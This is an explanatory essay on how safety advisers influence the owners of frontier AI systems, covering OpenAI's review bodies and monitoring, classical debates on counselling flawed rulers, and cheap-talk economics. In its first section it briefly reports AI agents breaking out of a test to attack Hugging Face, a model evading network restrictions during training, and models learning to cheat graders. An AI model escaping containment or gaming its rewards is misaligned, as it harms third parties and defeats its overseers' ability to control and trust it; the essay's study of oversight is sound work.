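# How safety advisers influence the owners of powerful AI systems

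## Who advises on safety inside AI companies and defence programmes, and who decides?

A safety adviser's job is to give information or recommendations about the safety of a system, without the power to make the final decision about it. The owner is the person or body with that power, such as a chief executive, a board of directors or a defence ministry. Economists call the owner the "principal". Most people who work on making powerful AI systems safe are advisers in this sense. They find a fault, propose a fix or ask for more testing, and someone else weighs the request against money, time and the purpose of the system. The arrangement is much older than AI. Ministers advised kings in this way, as did engineers who warned generals about accidental nuclear explosions.

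### The advisers, and how many there are

Safety advisers inside an AI company do different jobs. Alignment researchers develop training methods that make a model act as people intend. Testers look for harm a model could do and ways its safeguards fail. Some staff write the rules of behaviour that the company trains its models to follow, and product policy staff draft customers' terms of use. Review groups read the others' findings and recommend whether to go ahead. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025), the maker of ChatGPT, described a preparedness team that forecasts potentially catastrophic capabilities, research teams for safety and alignment, and platform safety teams that define usage policies, monitor models in use and take enforcement action.

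Defence programmes also have safety advisers. Test officials try out weapons and software in conditions close to real use and report how they performed. Weapon safety engineers study how a weapon could go off by accident or in the wrong hands, and design parts to prevent it. Responsible AI staff, a label used in both companies and the US Defense Department, work on matters such as fairness, safety and transparency. A commander or a minister decides whether to field the system.

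Companies also bring in outside testers and set the terms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot programme that followed appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Nobody has a good count of the people who work on AI safety. The most recent estimate comes from Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg opinion column published in March. Olson looked at how the companies are staffed and concluded that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". This implies a few hundred people, since an airliner on that route seats perhaps 200 to 400. Olson calls the estimate rough, and any such figure depends on what counts as a safety job. An engineer who builds the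 isolated environments for testing models may work in the security department. An alignment researcher's work may also make the product more useful, so a count by job title could include or exclude that researcher.

Reorganisations make the count even less clear, because the same specialists could appear on an organisation chart as one team or as three. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before, which OpenAI disputed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI said that its research leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

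Where safety advisers sit in a company may matter more than how many there are. When OpenAI's previous head of safety left in July 2026, the company put the safety department under its vice president of research and safety. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, argued that the merger would give safety engineers a much earlier say in model development, product design and launch decisions, according to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. That would be a real gain, but the merger also means that the advisers' boss answers for research progress as well as safety.

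### Where advice can enter

An adviser can act in each of the three settings a model passes through on its way to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes them as research, when the company keeps the model in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment); internal deployment, when staff use it; and external deployment.

The earliest opening is the training data. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the company sets the model tasks and rewards the attempts that an automated grader scores well. If the grader rewards cheating, the model learns to cheat, so a researcher who corrects the tasks or the grader changes the model itself. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises guidelines that OpenAI issued in September 2026:

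- Clean the training data, partly by manual review.
- Penalise models that exploit the test environment.
- Hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders, so that training does not teach the model to disguise it.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI set out "initial guidelines" and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the guidelines. Correcting the tasks is cheap before a large run but expensive afterwards, when the developer may have to pay for the computing time twice.

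OpenAI publishes its written rules for how its models should behave as the Model Spec. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent, and conceded that current models do not yet fully reflect the new text, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported. An adviser who secures a change to the wording may still wait months for a model that follows it.

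OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's procedure for the gravest risks, requires automated evaluations of every covered model before release, and reviewers can ask for "deep dives" such as laboratory studies or trials by outside experts. The framework covers three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each field has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The framework addresses only severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so advisers who worry about lesser harms have to work through other channels.

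After a bad test result, testers can recommend measures short of cancellation, such as making the model refuse certain requests, giving only vetted customers the full version, or starting with a small group and widening access later.

Monitoring is the last stage at which safety advisers can influence a system, and it continues for as long as the model runs. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after July 2026, when its AI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Staff who receive a warning that probably indicates a serious breach must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI has therefore delegated the decision to stop to these staff, but only for this narrow class of events.

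### Who recommends, who decides, who can reverse

The decision to release a model is different, and OpenAI's framework is unusually explicit about it. The April 2025 version still appears to be current. The company began rewriting it in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, but no new version appears among the posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page.

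Staff compile the test results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of senior employees from across the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff write a Safeguards Report on the planned protections and the risk that would remain. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose further safeguards or different conditions. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, receives the recommendation and makes the decision.

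| Body | Who sits on it | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Employees whom the leadership appoints for one-year terms | Assesses the evidence and recommends |
| OpenAI leadership | The chief executive or a delegate | Decides, and accepts any remaining risk |
| Safety and Security Committee | Directors of the nonprofit that controls the company | Reviews the decision; can require safeguards or halt the release |

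The group has little formal authority. OpenAI's leadership picks its members and chair and can decide without it; in OpenAI's wording, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". It must also try to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which steers it towards small changes. But the group does decide some questions itself. It approves the descriptions of how each kind of harm could come about, and it makes the final ruling when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. If the group has placed a model at High and found its safeguards inadequate, a chief executive who wants to release it has to overrule a documented finding, and employees can ask for a summary of that finding. Economists distinguish formal authority, which is the recognised right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and often lies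 with whoever has the information.

The board committee sits above OpenAI's chief executive, and on safety it acts as an owner rather than an adviser. The company's restructuring in October 2025 made the committee's powers clearer. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), it has an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even where the risk thresholds would permit the release, a power also described in Delaware's official announcement (Delaware News, 2025). On safety questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, though he may attend all of the company board's meetings (Fortune, 2025).

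Kolter testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that it had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the restructuring, relays this testimony and notes that outsiders don't know when or why the delays happened. The group also says that the committee consists of part-time directors and that there is no public evidence of dedicated staff. If that is right, the committee depends on the company it oversees for most of what it knows.

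OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. This document carries legal penalties, but it gives the Safety Advisory Group a smaller role than the older framework does. The group's recommendations inform the company's written justification for accepting a risk, and the document refers readers to the older framework for more on deployment decisions. As Not For Private Gain observe, the newer document does not list determining whether a model has crossed a threshold among the group's tasks.

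### What the owner has to weigh

Advisers work within the owner's safety budget, which is the money, computing power, delay and lost usefulness that the owner will accept for safety. Every owner has such a budget, even if no one writes it down.

A few weeks' delay looks expensive to an AI company largely because of its rivals. OpenAI's annual revenue rose from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August 2026, while Anthropic's rose from $9 billion to $47 billion between the end of 2025 and May 2026, according to unnamed insiders cited by ETV Bharat. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $1 trillion.

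Computing power is also scarce. According to Help Net Security, the monitoring that OpenAI introduced in 2026 adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the systems it covers. That computing power could otherwise serve customers or run experiments. Stoppages are more disruptive. After a model under training got past its network restrictions on 20 September 2026, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

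InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage when it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. The company was arguing for common industry standards at the time, so it had a reason to stress the disadvantage. But the same concern appears in its procedure, which allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones, provided that it admits this publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. A decision at another company can therefore reduce a safety adviser's influence.

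Military owners face different limits. The mission comes first, so before approving a lock that stops accidental launches, a commander will ask whether it could also slow an ordered one. Secrecy restricts who may examine a system. This affects civilian companies too, and OpenAI concedes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. In a chain of command, people must raise objections through a superior who may be responsible for the schedule, and going around that superior is a breach of discipline.

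### What counts as influence

An adviser's influence is the difference between what the owner did and what the owner would have done without the advice, but only what the owner did can be observed.

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 March. In late February a tester warns that it gives dangerous chemical advice, and the chief executive moves the release to 22 March. A late delivery of chips would have delayed the release to 15 March anyway, so the warning accounts for only one week of the delay. If the chips had arrived another week later, the tester would have had no influence on the date, yet the warning, the announcement and the new date would have looked the same. The chief executive might well credit the warning in public, since caution sounds better than a supply problem.

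OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and after testers supplied early evidence that Astra, its next model, might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Astra did reach it, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* of 1 September. Outsiders can only guess whether the company would have paused after the attack alone or on the evidence alone.

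Influence can also be missed. A product manager who expects the review group to object may fix a fault before the review, so the record will show an approval with no dispute. Influence does not always make a system safer. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June 2026, about two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's incident responders traced suspicious activity to the evaluation that later went wrong, and advised that stopping it "was not required". If managers would otherwise have stopped the test, that advice had a large influence and reduced safety.

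The best evidence of an adviser's influence is usually a plan written before the advice arrived, such as a launch date, a budget or a draft of the rules. The plan is a starting point for estimating what the owner would have done without the advice, although other causes must still be ruled out if the owner did something different.

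## What did earlier thinkers say about advising a flawed ruler?

Earlier writers on counsel asked whether a wise person should advise a bad ruler at all, and if so, how. They wrote little about how to measure an adviser's influence, because people who advised kings seldom had a written plan to compare the king's decision with. Several wrote from experience. Seneca served the Roman emperor Nero, Han Feizi died in a Chinese king's prison, and Machiavelli wrote *The Prince* after losing his post in Florence. The fullest debate is in *Utopia* (1516), which the English lawyer Thomas More finished while Henry VIII's government was recruiting him.

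### The debate in More's *Utopia*

In Book I of Thomas More's *Utopia*, More's friend Peter Giles asks Raphael Hythloday, a fictional traveller who has studied the governments of many countries, why he doesn't join a king's council. A character called More also urges him to do so. He argues that good and evil flow from a ruler to the whole nation as if from a spring, so a philosopher can do the most good by advising one.

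Scholars disagree about whether this character speaks for the author. Lakowski (1996), in *The Dialogue in Book I of Utopia*, distinguishes several voices called "More" in the book and thinks the real man cannot be identified with any of them. The study *Thomas More's Utopia* takes the opposite view, that the character's defence of service was More's own conviction. More had reason to see both sides of the question of service. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas More*, he probably wrote Book I after his return to London in late 1515, when court business was taking up more of his time. A few years earlier he had translated a letter in which the Italian philosopher Pico della Mirandola argued that philosophers cannot serve anyone.

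Hythloday objects first that most rulers care more about winning new kingdoms than about governing the ones they have. He says their councillors think themselves too wise to need advice and treat a good idea from abroad as a threat to their reputations. If they can't find a fault in it, they say the old ways were good enough for their ancestors. But they praise even the silliest remarks of the ruler's favourites.

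He then imagines two council meetings. At the first, the French king's advisers are working out how to keep Milan, retake Naples and annex Burgundy, while bribing some neighbours and secretly backing a pretender to the English throne. Hythloday would tell the king to leave Italy alone, because France is already too large for one man to govern. He would add the story of the Achorians, an invented people who conquered a second kingdom for their king, found it as much trouble to hold as to win, and made him choose which kingdom to keep.

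At the other meeting, the advisers want to fill the treasury. One would raise the value of the currency when the king pays his debts and lower it when he collects taxes. Another would fake a war as an excuse to raise money, and a third would revive forgotten laws to fine people for breaking them. Hythloday would answer that a king is safer when his people are rich. He would recommend the law of the Macarians, another invented people, whose king swears never to hold more than a thousand pounds of gold. He asks whether the councillors would listen, and the character More admits that they would not.

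More doesn't defend the councils, but he thinks Hythloday is offering them the wrong kind of advice. In Gerald Malsbary's translation, from More's *Utopia & Selected Epigrams* (2023), he contrasts an "academic philosophy", in which the adviser makes the same speech everywhere, with one that "knows the stage it plays on". An actor who walks into a comedy and recites a philosopher's speech from a tragedy spoils the play, even if the speech is better than the play. More says an adviser shouldn't press arguments he knows the council will reject. He should take "an indirect approach", and if he can't make a policy good, he should "make it the least bad" he can. More compares giving up on a flawed council to abandoning a ship in a storm because the sailors can't control the winds.

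The advice is rather vague, and the character gives no example of it working. Following it at the French council would presumably mean dropping the speech about Italy and warning that one part of the scheme, such as the secret support for the pretender, might bring England into the war.

Hythloday is not persuaded, and says he cannot tell lies. He argues that if he left out everything that sounds strange to people with bad habits, he would have to leave out most of what Christ taught. He thinks preachers have already tried More's method, bending Christian teaching to fit people's conduct as a builder bends a soft lead measuring strip to fit a stone, and that this only let people do wrong with an easier conscience.

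Hythloday's strongest claim is that an adviser at court cannot keep quiet or look the other way. He must openly approve the worst plans, and anyone who praises them half-heartedly looks like a spy or a traitor. If he disagrees, he has no effect, and if he agrees, he helps the madness along. In time his colleagues corrupt him, or he stays honest and they use his good name to hide what they do. Hythloday borrows an image from Plato's *Republic*, in which a wise man sees a crowd standing in the rain. He stays indoors because he knows that he can't persuade them to come in and that going out would only get him wet too.

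### Testing both cases

Hythloday tells his best story to show that nobody listens, but it is awkward for his argument. He recalls a dinner some eighteen years earlier at the table of Cardinal John Morton, the Lord Chancellor of England, where a lawyer praised the hanging of thieves, sometimes twenty on a single gallows. Hythloday replied that hanging was too cruel a punishment for theft and didn't prevent it, because people who couldn't earn a living had to steal. He proposed forced labour instead, with the hope of freedom for those who behaved well. The lawyer said this would endanger the whole nation, and the other guests agreed.

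Morton said that nobody could tell whether a milder treatment would work, because nobody had tried it. He suggested that the king postpone one condemned thief's execution and test the treatment on him. If it failed, the hanging could go ahead. More writes that the guests at once praised the idea they had just despised, especially a remark about vagabonds that Morton had added himself.

Hythloday tells the story to show that courtiers are flatterers, and it does. But Morton, the most powerful man in the room, listened to him and moved some way towards his view. Knight (2025), in *The Utopia within Utopia (1516)*, compared Hythloday's other proposals with English legislation and found that nearly all of them matched laws from Morton's time as chancellor. An act of 1489–90, for instance, required landowners to maintain or restore farmhouses on pain of losing half their profits. Hythloday was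 therefore recommending Morton's own policies to him, and on these subjects his advice, however wise, had no influence. But his advice on theft was new, and Morton moved from hanging every thief to an experiment on one of them.

More invented the scene, and he doesn't say that any thief got the reprieve. Still, it shows a weakness in Hythloday's choice between useless dissent and guilty agreement. Morton suggested a small change that was easy to make and that the king could reverse, which was neither what Hythloday asked for nor what the lawyer wanted. The result would have given the next adviser some evidence to cite.

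Hythloday could reply that a small improvement may make a bad policy last longer. If an adviser persuades the second council to cheat less on the currency, the public may put up with the fraud for twenty years instead of rebelling after two. The character More has no answer to this. He advises making things "the least bad", but doesn't explain how to compare a mild abuse that lasts with a severe one that soon collapses.

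More's own career is relevant to the claim that courts demand open approval. He joined the King's Council in 1518. Early biographers wrote that he joined under duress, but *Thomas More's Utopia* finds no hard evidence of this. He became Lord Chancellor in 1529 and resigned in 1532 as Henry broke with Rome over his first marriage. When Parliament imposed an oath supporting the king's new marriage and its heirs, More refused to swear it and wouldn't say why. Henry did not accept his silence and had him beheaded in July 1535, after fourteen months in the Tower.

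Hythloday had predicted almost exactly this. But it happened over a single question, the one Henry cared about most, after More had been in royal service for over a decade. Advisers do seem to need to approve openly when a ruler has staked his position on a policy and wants everyone to be seen supporting it. That need is much weaker in ordinary business, where a ruler may not yet have made up his mind, as Morton had not.

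### Plato's doctor and Seneca's letter

Hythloday cites Plato as someone who tried to advise a tyrant and failed. The story comes from the *Seventh Letter*, an account written in Plato's name of his visits to Syracuse, a Greek city in Sicily. Plato's follower Dion was related by marriage to the city's young ruler, Dionysius II. According to the letter, Dion urged Plato to come at once, hoping that Dionysius too might come to love philosophy and that this would make the whole city happier. Plato went in about 367 BCE, partly because he would have been ashamed to seem like someone who only talked and never acted.

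Within about four months, Dionysius accused Dion of plotting and banished him. Plato came back in 361 and tested whether Dionysius was serious by describing how much work philosophy takes. Dionysius failed the test because he wanted to be known as a philosopher without doing the work. He kept Plato in Syracuse against his will until friends in southern Italy sent a ship.

In the letter, Plato compares an adviser to a doctor whose patient lives in an unhealthy way. The doctor should first tell the patient to change his way of life, and if the patient refuses, a self-respecting doctor stops advising him. Similarly, an adviser should turn down rulers who won't let him suggest changes to the constitution and only want to know the easiest way to get what they desire. He should speak up in his own country if it might do some good and won't get him killed, but he must not use force against it.

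This is stricter than medicine usually is, since a doctor who can't stop a patient from drinking can still set his broken arm. The comparison works better when the treatment itself lets the patient keep drinking, which is close to Hythloday's worry about helping to sustain a bad policy.

Scholars have long disagreed about whether Plato wrote the letter. Myles Burnyeat and Michael Frede argued against it in *The Pseudo-Platonic Seventh Letter* (2015), while others accept it as his or attribute it to a follower who knew the events. The strength of the argument about the doctor doesn't depend on who wrote it. The doubt does make the account of Syracuse less reliable, and even if Plato wrote the letter, he was defending himself after his mission had failed.

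Seneca stayed with his ruler for much longer than Plato did with his. Nero became emperor in 54 CE at sixteen, and his chief advisers were Seneca, his former tutor, and Burrus, who commanded the imperial guard. The main account is *The Annals*, which Tacitus wrote about half a century after the events. Tacitus believed that the killings at the start of the reign would have continued if Burrus and Seneca hadn't stepped in.

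Seneca and Burrus advised Nero in the indirect way that the character More recommends in Thomas More's *Utopia*. When Nero was receiving envoys from Armenia, his mother, Agrippina, moved to join him on the platform as if she were joint ruler. Seneca told Nero to step down and greet her, which kept her from presiding and made Nero look like a dutiful son. The two advisers also tolerated some of Nero's pleasures, including an affair with a former slave, hoping to keep him from worse.

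In AD 59 Nero decided to kill his mother, Agrippina. His agents put her on a boat designed to fall apart at sea, but she swam to safety, and he sent for his advisers Seneca and Burrus in a panic. Tacitus doesn't know whether they had already heard of the plot. After a long silence, Seneca looked at Burrus and asked whether the soldiers should be ordered to kill her. Burrus answered that the guard wouldn't harm a member of the imperial family, and that the man who had arranged the boat should kill her himself. The man did so. Nero then sent the Senate a letter accusing Agrippina of trying to assassinate him. Romans blamed Seneca for writing it, because such an elaborate defence amounted to a confession.

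It's hard to say what Seneca achieved by helping Nero. Perhaps he thought he could go on restraining Nero if he gave way on this. But Tacitus judged that Seneca lost his power when Burrus died in 62, so the letter gained him about three more years of influence at most. His enemies began to attack him over his great wealth. Tacitus reports that Seneca offered Nero his property and asked to retire. Nero complimented him but refused, saying that people would think Seneca had retired out of fear of Nero's cruelty. Seneca thanked him, stopped receiving crowds of visitors and mostly stayed at home. Three years later Nero accused him of joining a conspiracy and ordered him to kill himself.

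The senator Thrasea Paetus walked out when the Senate voted thanksgivings after the death of Nero's mother, Agrippina. Tacitus remarks that Thrasea endangered himself without making anyone else freer. In AD 62, when the magistrate Antistius faced death for reciting verses that mocked Nero, Thrasea instead praised the emperor, sharply criticised Antistius, and argued that exile was punishment enough under so good a ruler. Most senators voted with him. Nero was annoyed but let the sentence of exile stand.

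Thrasea's speech is stronger evidence for the indirect approach than anything Tacitus says about Seneca. Another senator had already proposed execution and others had backed it, so we know roughly what would have happened if Thrasea had kept quiet. To make his case, Thrasea had to give some flattery to Nero, who was a murderer.

### Reading the ruler's mind, and opposing him

Chinese writers of the third century BCE also had to deal with kings who could kill an adviser on a whim. Han Feizi, a nobleman from the state of Han, described the problem in "The Difficulties of Persuasion", an essay in Burton Watson's translation, *Han Feizi* (2003). He says the hard part is finding out what the ruler really wants and fitting one's words to it, not having the knowledge or courage to speak. A ruler who wants a noble reputation will look down on an adviser who talks about profit, and one who wants profit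 will find talk of reputation useless. A ruler who secretly wants profit but claims to care about honour will follow the profitable advice and get rid of the person who gave it.

Han Feizi tells the adviser to manage the ruler's pride by dwelling on whatever the ruler is proud of, keeping quiet about whatever shames him, and finding a public justification for what the ruler privately wants. If the ruler likes to seem clever, Han Feizi says the adviser should supply him with material and pretend not to know the answer.

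Han Feizi warned that an adviser can be punished for being right. In one of his stories, Duke Wu of Zheng plans to attack the neighbouring state of Hu. He marries his daughter to its ruler, then asks his ministers which state to attack. When one of them suggests Hu, the duke has him executed for proposing war on a friend. The minister had named the right target, but the duke needed to condemn the idea to make Hu feel safe. Hu hears of the execution and relaxes its defences, and Zheng conquers it. Han Feizi compares a ruler to a dragon that is tame enough to ride but has scales under its throat that nobody may touch.

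Han Feizi wanted the adviser to use this indirect speech, which can look like flattery, to earn the chance to speak openly later. After long service, when the ruler trusts him, the adviser can set out benefits and harms plainly and point out right and wrong without being punished. Hythloday would say that by then the adviser has become a courtier, and Han Feizi offers no safeguard against that. Han Feizi's own skill did not save him either. The king of Qin admired his writings, but a rival turned the king against him, and he died in prison in 233 BCE, by poison according to the traditional account.

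The followers of Confucius believed that a minister had a duty to remonstrate with his ruler, which means telling him to his face that he is wrong. *Zi Dao*, a chapter of the book attributed to the Confucian thinker Xunzi (on the Chinese Text Project), tells of a duke who asks Confucius whether a minister who obeys his ruler's commands is loyal. Confucius refuses to answer and leaves. His student Zigong thinks the answer is obviously yes. Confucius calls him petty and says that a great state with four ministers who dared to object would not lose its territory.

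Xunzi served as an adviser in the state of Qi and an administrator in Chu, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In his chapter "The Way to Be a Minister," he ranks the ways a minister can respond when the ruler's plans endanger the state.

| Form of opposition | What the minister does | One of Xunzi's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Remonstrance | Objects, and leaves if the ruler won't listen | Yi Yin, minister to the founder of the Shang dynasty |
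| Contention | Objects, and dies if the ruler won't listen | Bi Gan, whom the last Shang king killed |
| Assistance | Joins with other officials to force the ruler to correct himself | Lord Pingyuan of Zhao |
| Opposition | Defies the ruler's orders, or takes over his authority, to save the state | Lord Xinling of Wei |

Lord Xinling's case shows how far the last of these goes. In 257 BCE he had someone steal his king's military token, used it to take command of the army, and marched to rescue a neighbouring state against the king's wishes. Xunzi approves because this saved the country from danger and the king from disgrace. But Lord Xinling was arguably no longer acting as an adviser, since he had made the decision himself.

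"Assistance" is the more useful idea for someone who wants to stay an adviser. More's two speakers both imagine one man facing a hostile council, while Xunzi considers officials acting together. He expects the ruler to give in, unhappily, because the ruler can't manage without them. Acting together also weakens Hythloday's reply that a reluctant minister would be treated as a traitor, since a ruler would find it much harder to treat a dozen ministers that way.

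Xunzi says a minister should object frankly to a middling ruler, but if he is stuck under a violent one, he should handle him like an unbroken horse. When the ruler is frightened, the minister can get him to correct a fault, and when the ruler is pleased, he may accept guidance. In the meantime, the minister fixes what he can. This is very close to what the character More recommends, but Xunzi recommends it only to those who can't leave.

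### Machiavelli on the unwise prince

Machiavelli looked at the same relationship from the ruler's side. In chapters 22 and 23 of *The Prince*, written in 1513, he says that people judge a prince's intelligence by the ministers he chooses. A prince need not be brilliant, as long as he can tell good advice from bad. His main danger is flattery. He can escape it only by letting people know that the truth won't offend him, but if everyone feels free to tell him the truth, he loses their respect.

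Machiavelli advises the prince to choose a few wise men and let only them speak freely, and only about what he asks. He should ask them about everything, make up his own mind, and show them that he values frankness. This arrangement protects advisers better than anything Hythloday, in More's *Utopia*, expected to find at court, but it doesn't allow them to raise a danger the prince hasn't thought to ask about.

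Machiavelli argues that a prince who isn't wise himself can't get good advice. If he has several advisers, they will disagree, and he won't be able to reconcile them. Each will think of his own interests, and the prince won't notice or know how to correct it. The one exception is a prince who happens to put himself entirely in the hands of one very able man, but that wouldn't last, because the man would soon take the state for himself. Machiavelli concludes that good advice depends on the prince's wisdom and can't make him wise.

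The early years of Nero's reign are a partial counterexample to this. The young Nero was not wise, but he had two good advisers for several years, and neither tried to take his throne. Tacitus says they succeeded because they agreed with each other, which he thought rare among people who share power. They gave Nero the same advice, so he never had to choose between them. Machiavelli was right that such an arrangement doesn't last, but this one ended because Nero grew up and wanted to decide for himself.

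### What divides them

These writers disagree partly because they wanted different things from advice. Plato hoped to change Dionysius's character, and would help a ruler only if he was willing to change. Hythloday accepts that standard and concludes that kings will never meet it. Machiavelli thinks a ruler must already be wise to benefit from advice. The character More only needs a better decision, which a ruler can make without becoming a better man. The historical cases give little hope of reforming a ruler's character, since Dionysius and Nero were taught by two of the most famous philosophers of the ancient world and neither reformed. More's approach fares better, since Antistius kept his life in 62 even though Nero was no gentler than before.

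Indirect speech can be honest or dishonest, depending on what the adviser does. An adviser who waits for the right moment, or leaves out an argument that would only cause offence, is not lying. Han Feizi's adviser, who feigns ignorance and presents the ruler's private wishes as public duty, is deceiving the man he serves. Seneca's letter to the Senate deceived other people on the ruler's behalf, which is worse. Hythloday is too quick to call all of these lying. He is more convincing when he argues that a court pushes people from the milder kinds towards the worse ones, and Seneca's career supports this.

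They also disagree about when an adviser should leave. Plato's adviser leaves as soon as the ruler refuses to change his way of life. Xunzi's leaves only when the ruler has ignored a warning about a danger to the state. The character More doesn't think failure is ever a sufficient reason to leave, because things might be worse without the adviser. None of them explains how an adviser who has made many small compromises can tell when they outweigh the good he does. Twentieth-century writers on complicity and resignation took up that problem. An adviser who waits too long may also be unable to leave. Seneca asked to go only after he had lost the power to restrain Nero, and by then Nero wouldn't release him.

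## When does it pay an owner to listen to an adviser with different aims?

Machiavelli thought that only a wise prince could benefit from advice. Economists have studied a narrower problem, in which the owner is sensible but less informed than his adviser, whose aims differ slightly from his own. He can consider her motives when she advises him, and she knows that he will. In these models, "bias" means the gap between the adviser's aims and the owner's. A biased adviser may be perfectly accurate, and the public might well prefer her aims to his.

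### What a small bias does to advice

Most later work starts from the model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). An adviser learns something the owner doesn't know and sends him a message, and then the owner acts. She gives up nothing to send the message, he can't check what she says, and it commits neither of them to anything. Economists call this "cheap talk".

Let t be the true risk of releasing a system, on a scale from 0 to 1. The adviser knows t, while the owner knows only that every value is equally likely. The owner chooses a level of caution, a, which could be the length of a delay or the strictness of the safeguards. He wants a to equal t, and his loss is (a − t)², so doubling his error quadruples his loss. The adviser wants a to equal t + 0.05, so her bias is 0.05 and her loss is (a − t − 0.05)².

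Without advice, the owner does best to choose 0.5, and his average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If the adviser told him the exact risk, he would lose nothing, but she has a reason to exaggerate. If the risk is 0.40, she wants caution of 0.45, so she reports 0.45 if he believes her reports. Once he learns to subtract 0.05, she adds 0.10, and before long her exact figures give him no information.

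Rough statements survive, because when there are only a few possible messages, exaggerating means making a big jump. Suppose the adviser can say "low", "medium" or "high":

| Message | True risk | Owner's response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.3 |
| High | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

When the risk is 0.40, the adviser still wants caution of 0.45. Saying "medium" gets her 0.15 less caution than she wants, and saying "high" gets her 0.283 more, so she truthfully says "medium".

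Two conditions determine the cut-offs. The owner learns only which interval the risk lies in, so he sets caution at its midpoint. At each cut-off, the adviser must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, so the caution she wants there is halfway between his two responses. Together these conditions make each interval longer than the one below it by four times the bias, which is 0.2 here. If the lowest interval has length x, then x + (x + 0.2) + (x + 0.4) = 1, which gives x = 0.133. Four messages would require 4x + 1.2 = 1, which is impossible because x would be negative, so she can credibly send at most three.

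The owner's average loss falls to about 0.016, so even this crude advice removes four-fifths of the loss he would have without it. But the high warnings are the vaguest, because "high" covers more than half the scale and the owner responds to a risk of 0.95 exactly as he does to one of 0.5. That is a serious problem for safety advisers, whose work matters most in the worst cases. The pattern would reverse for a product manager who wanted less caution than the owner, and who would be precise about high risks and vague about low ones.

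The vagueness hurts the adviser too. Her average loss is the owner's plus 0.0025, or about 0.018. If she could commit to telling the truth, it would be only 0.0025.

Three messages is also only the best case. The same bias allows a pattern with two messages, and one in which the adviser babbles and the owner ignores her. When she babbles and he ignores her, neither can do better by changing their behavior alone, since he has no reason to listen to noise and she has no reason to speak carefully to someone who isn't listening. They could be stuck in this pattern even if they agree about almost everything.

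The lowest interval shrinks as the bias grows and disappears when the bias reaches 0.25. At that level or above, nothing the adviser says about how much caution to take is credible.

The model assumes that the adviser already knows the risk. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015), learning takes effort, and the adviser passes on everything she learns because she has no reason to gather detail that she would later have to leave vague. Some vague safety reports may therefore be complete accounts of testing that stopped early.

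### Letting the adviser decide

If the adviser in the example made the decision herself, she would set caution at t + 0.05 every time. The owner's loss would be 0.05², or 0.0025, about a sixth of what he loses by listening to her and deciding for himself. The same sums for other biases give:

| Bias | Most messages she can credibly send | Owner's loss if he listens and decides | Owner's loss if she decides |
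|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 0.30 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.090 |

In this example, whenever the adviser can say anything useful, the owner does better by letting her decide. Dessein (2002) showed more generally in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that delegating is better for the owner than listening, as long as the conflict is not too large compared with the owner's uncertainty. He also found that an owner who delegates but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates outright, except when the conflict is extreme. An adviser who fears a veto has a reason to distort her proposals, and then the owner loses some of the information he gave up control to get.

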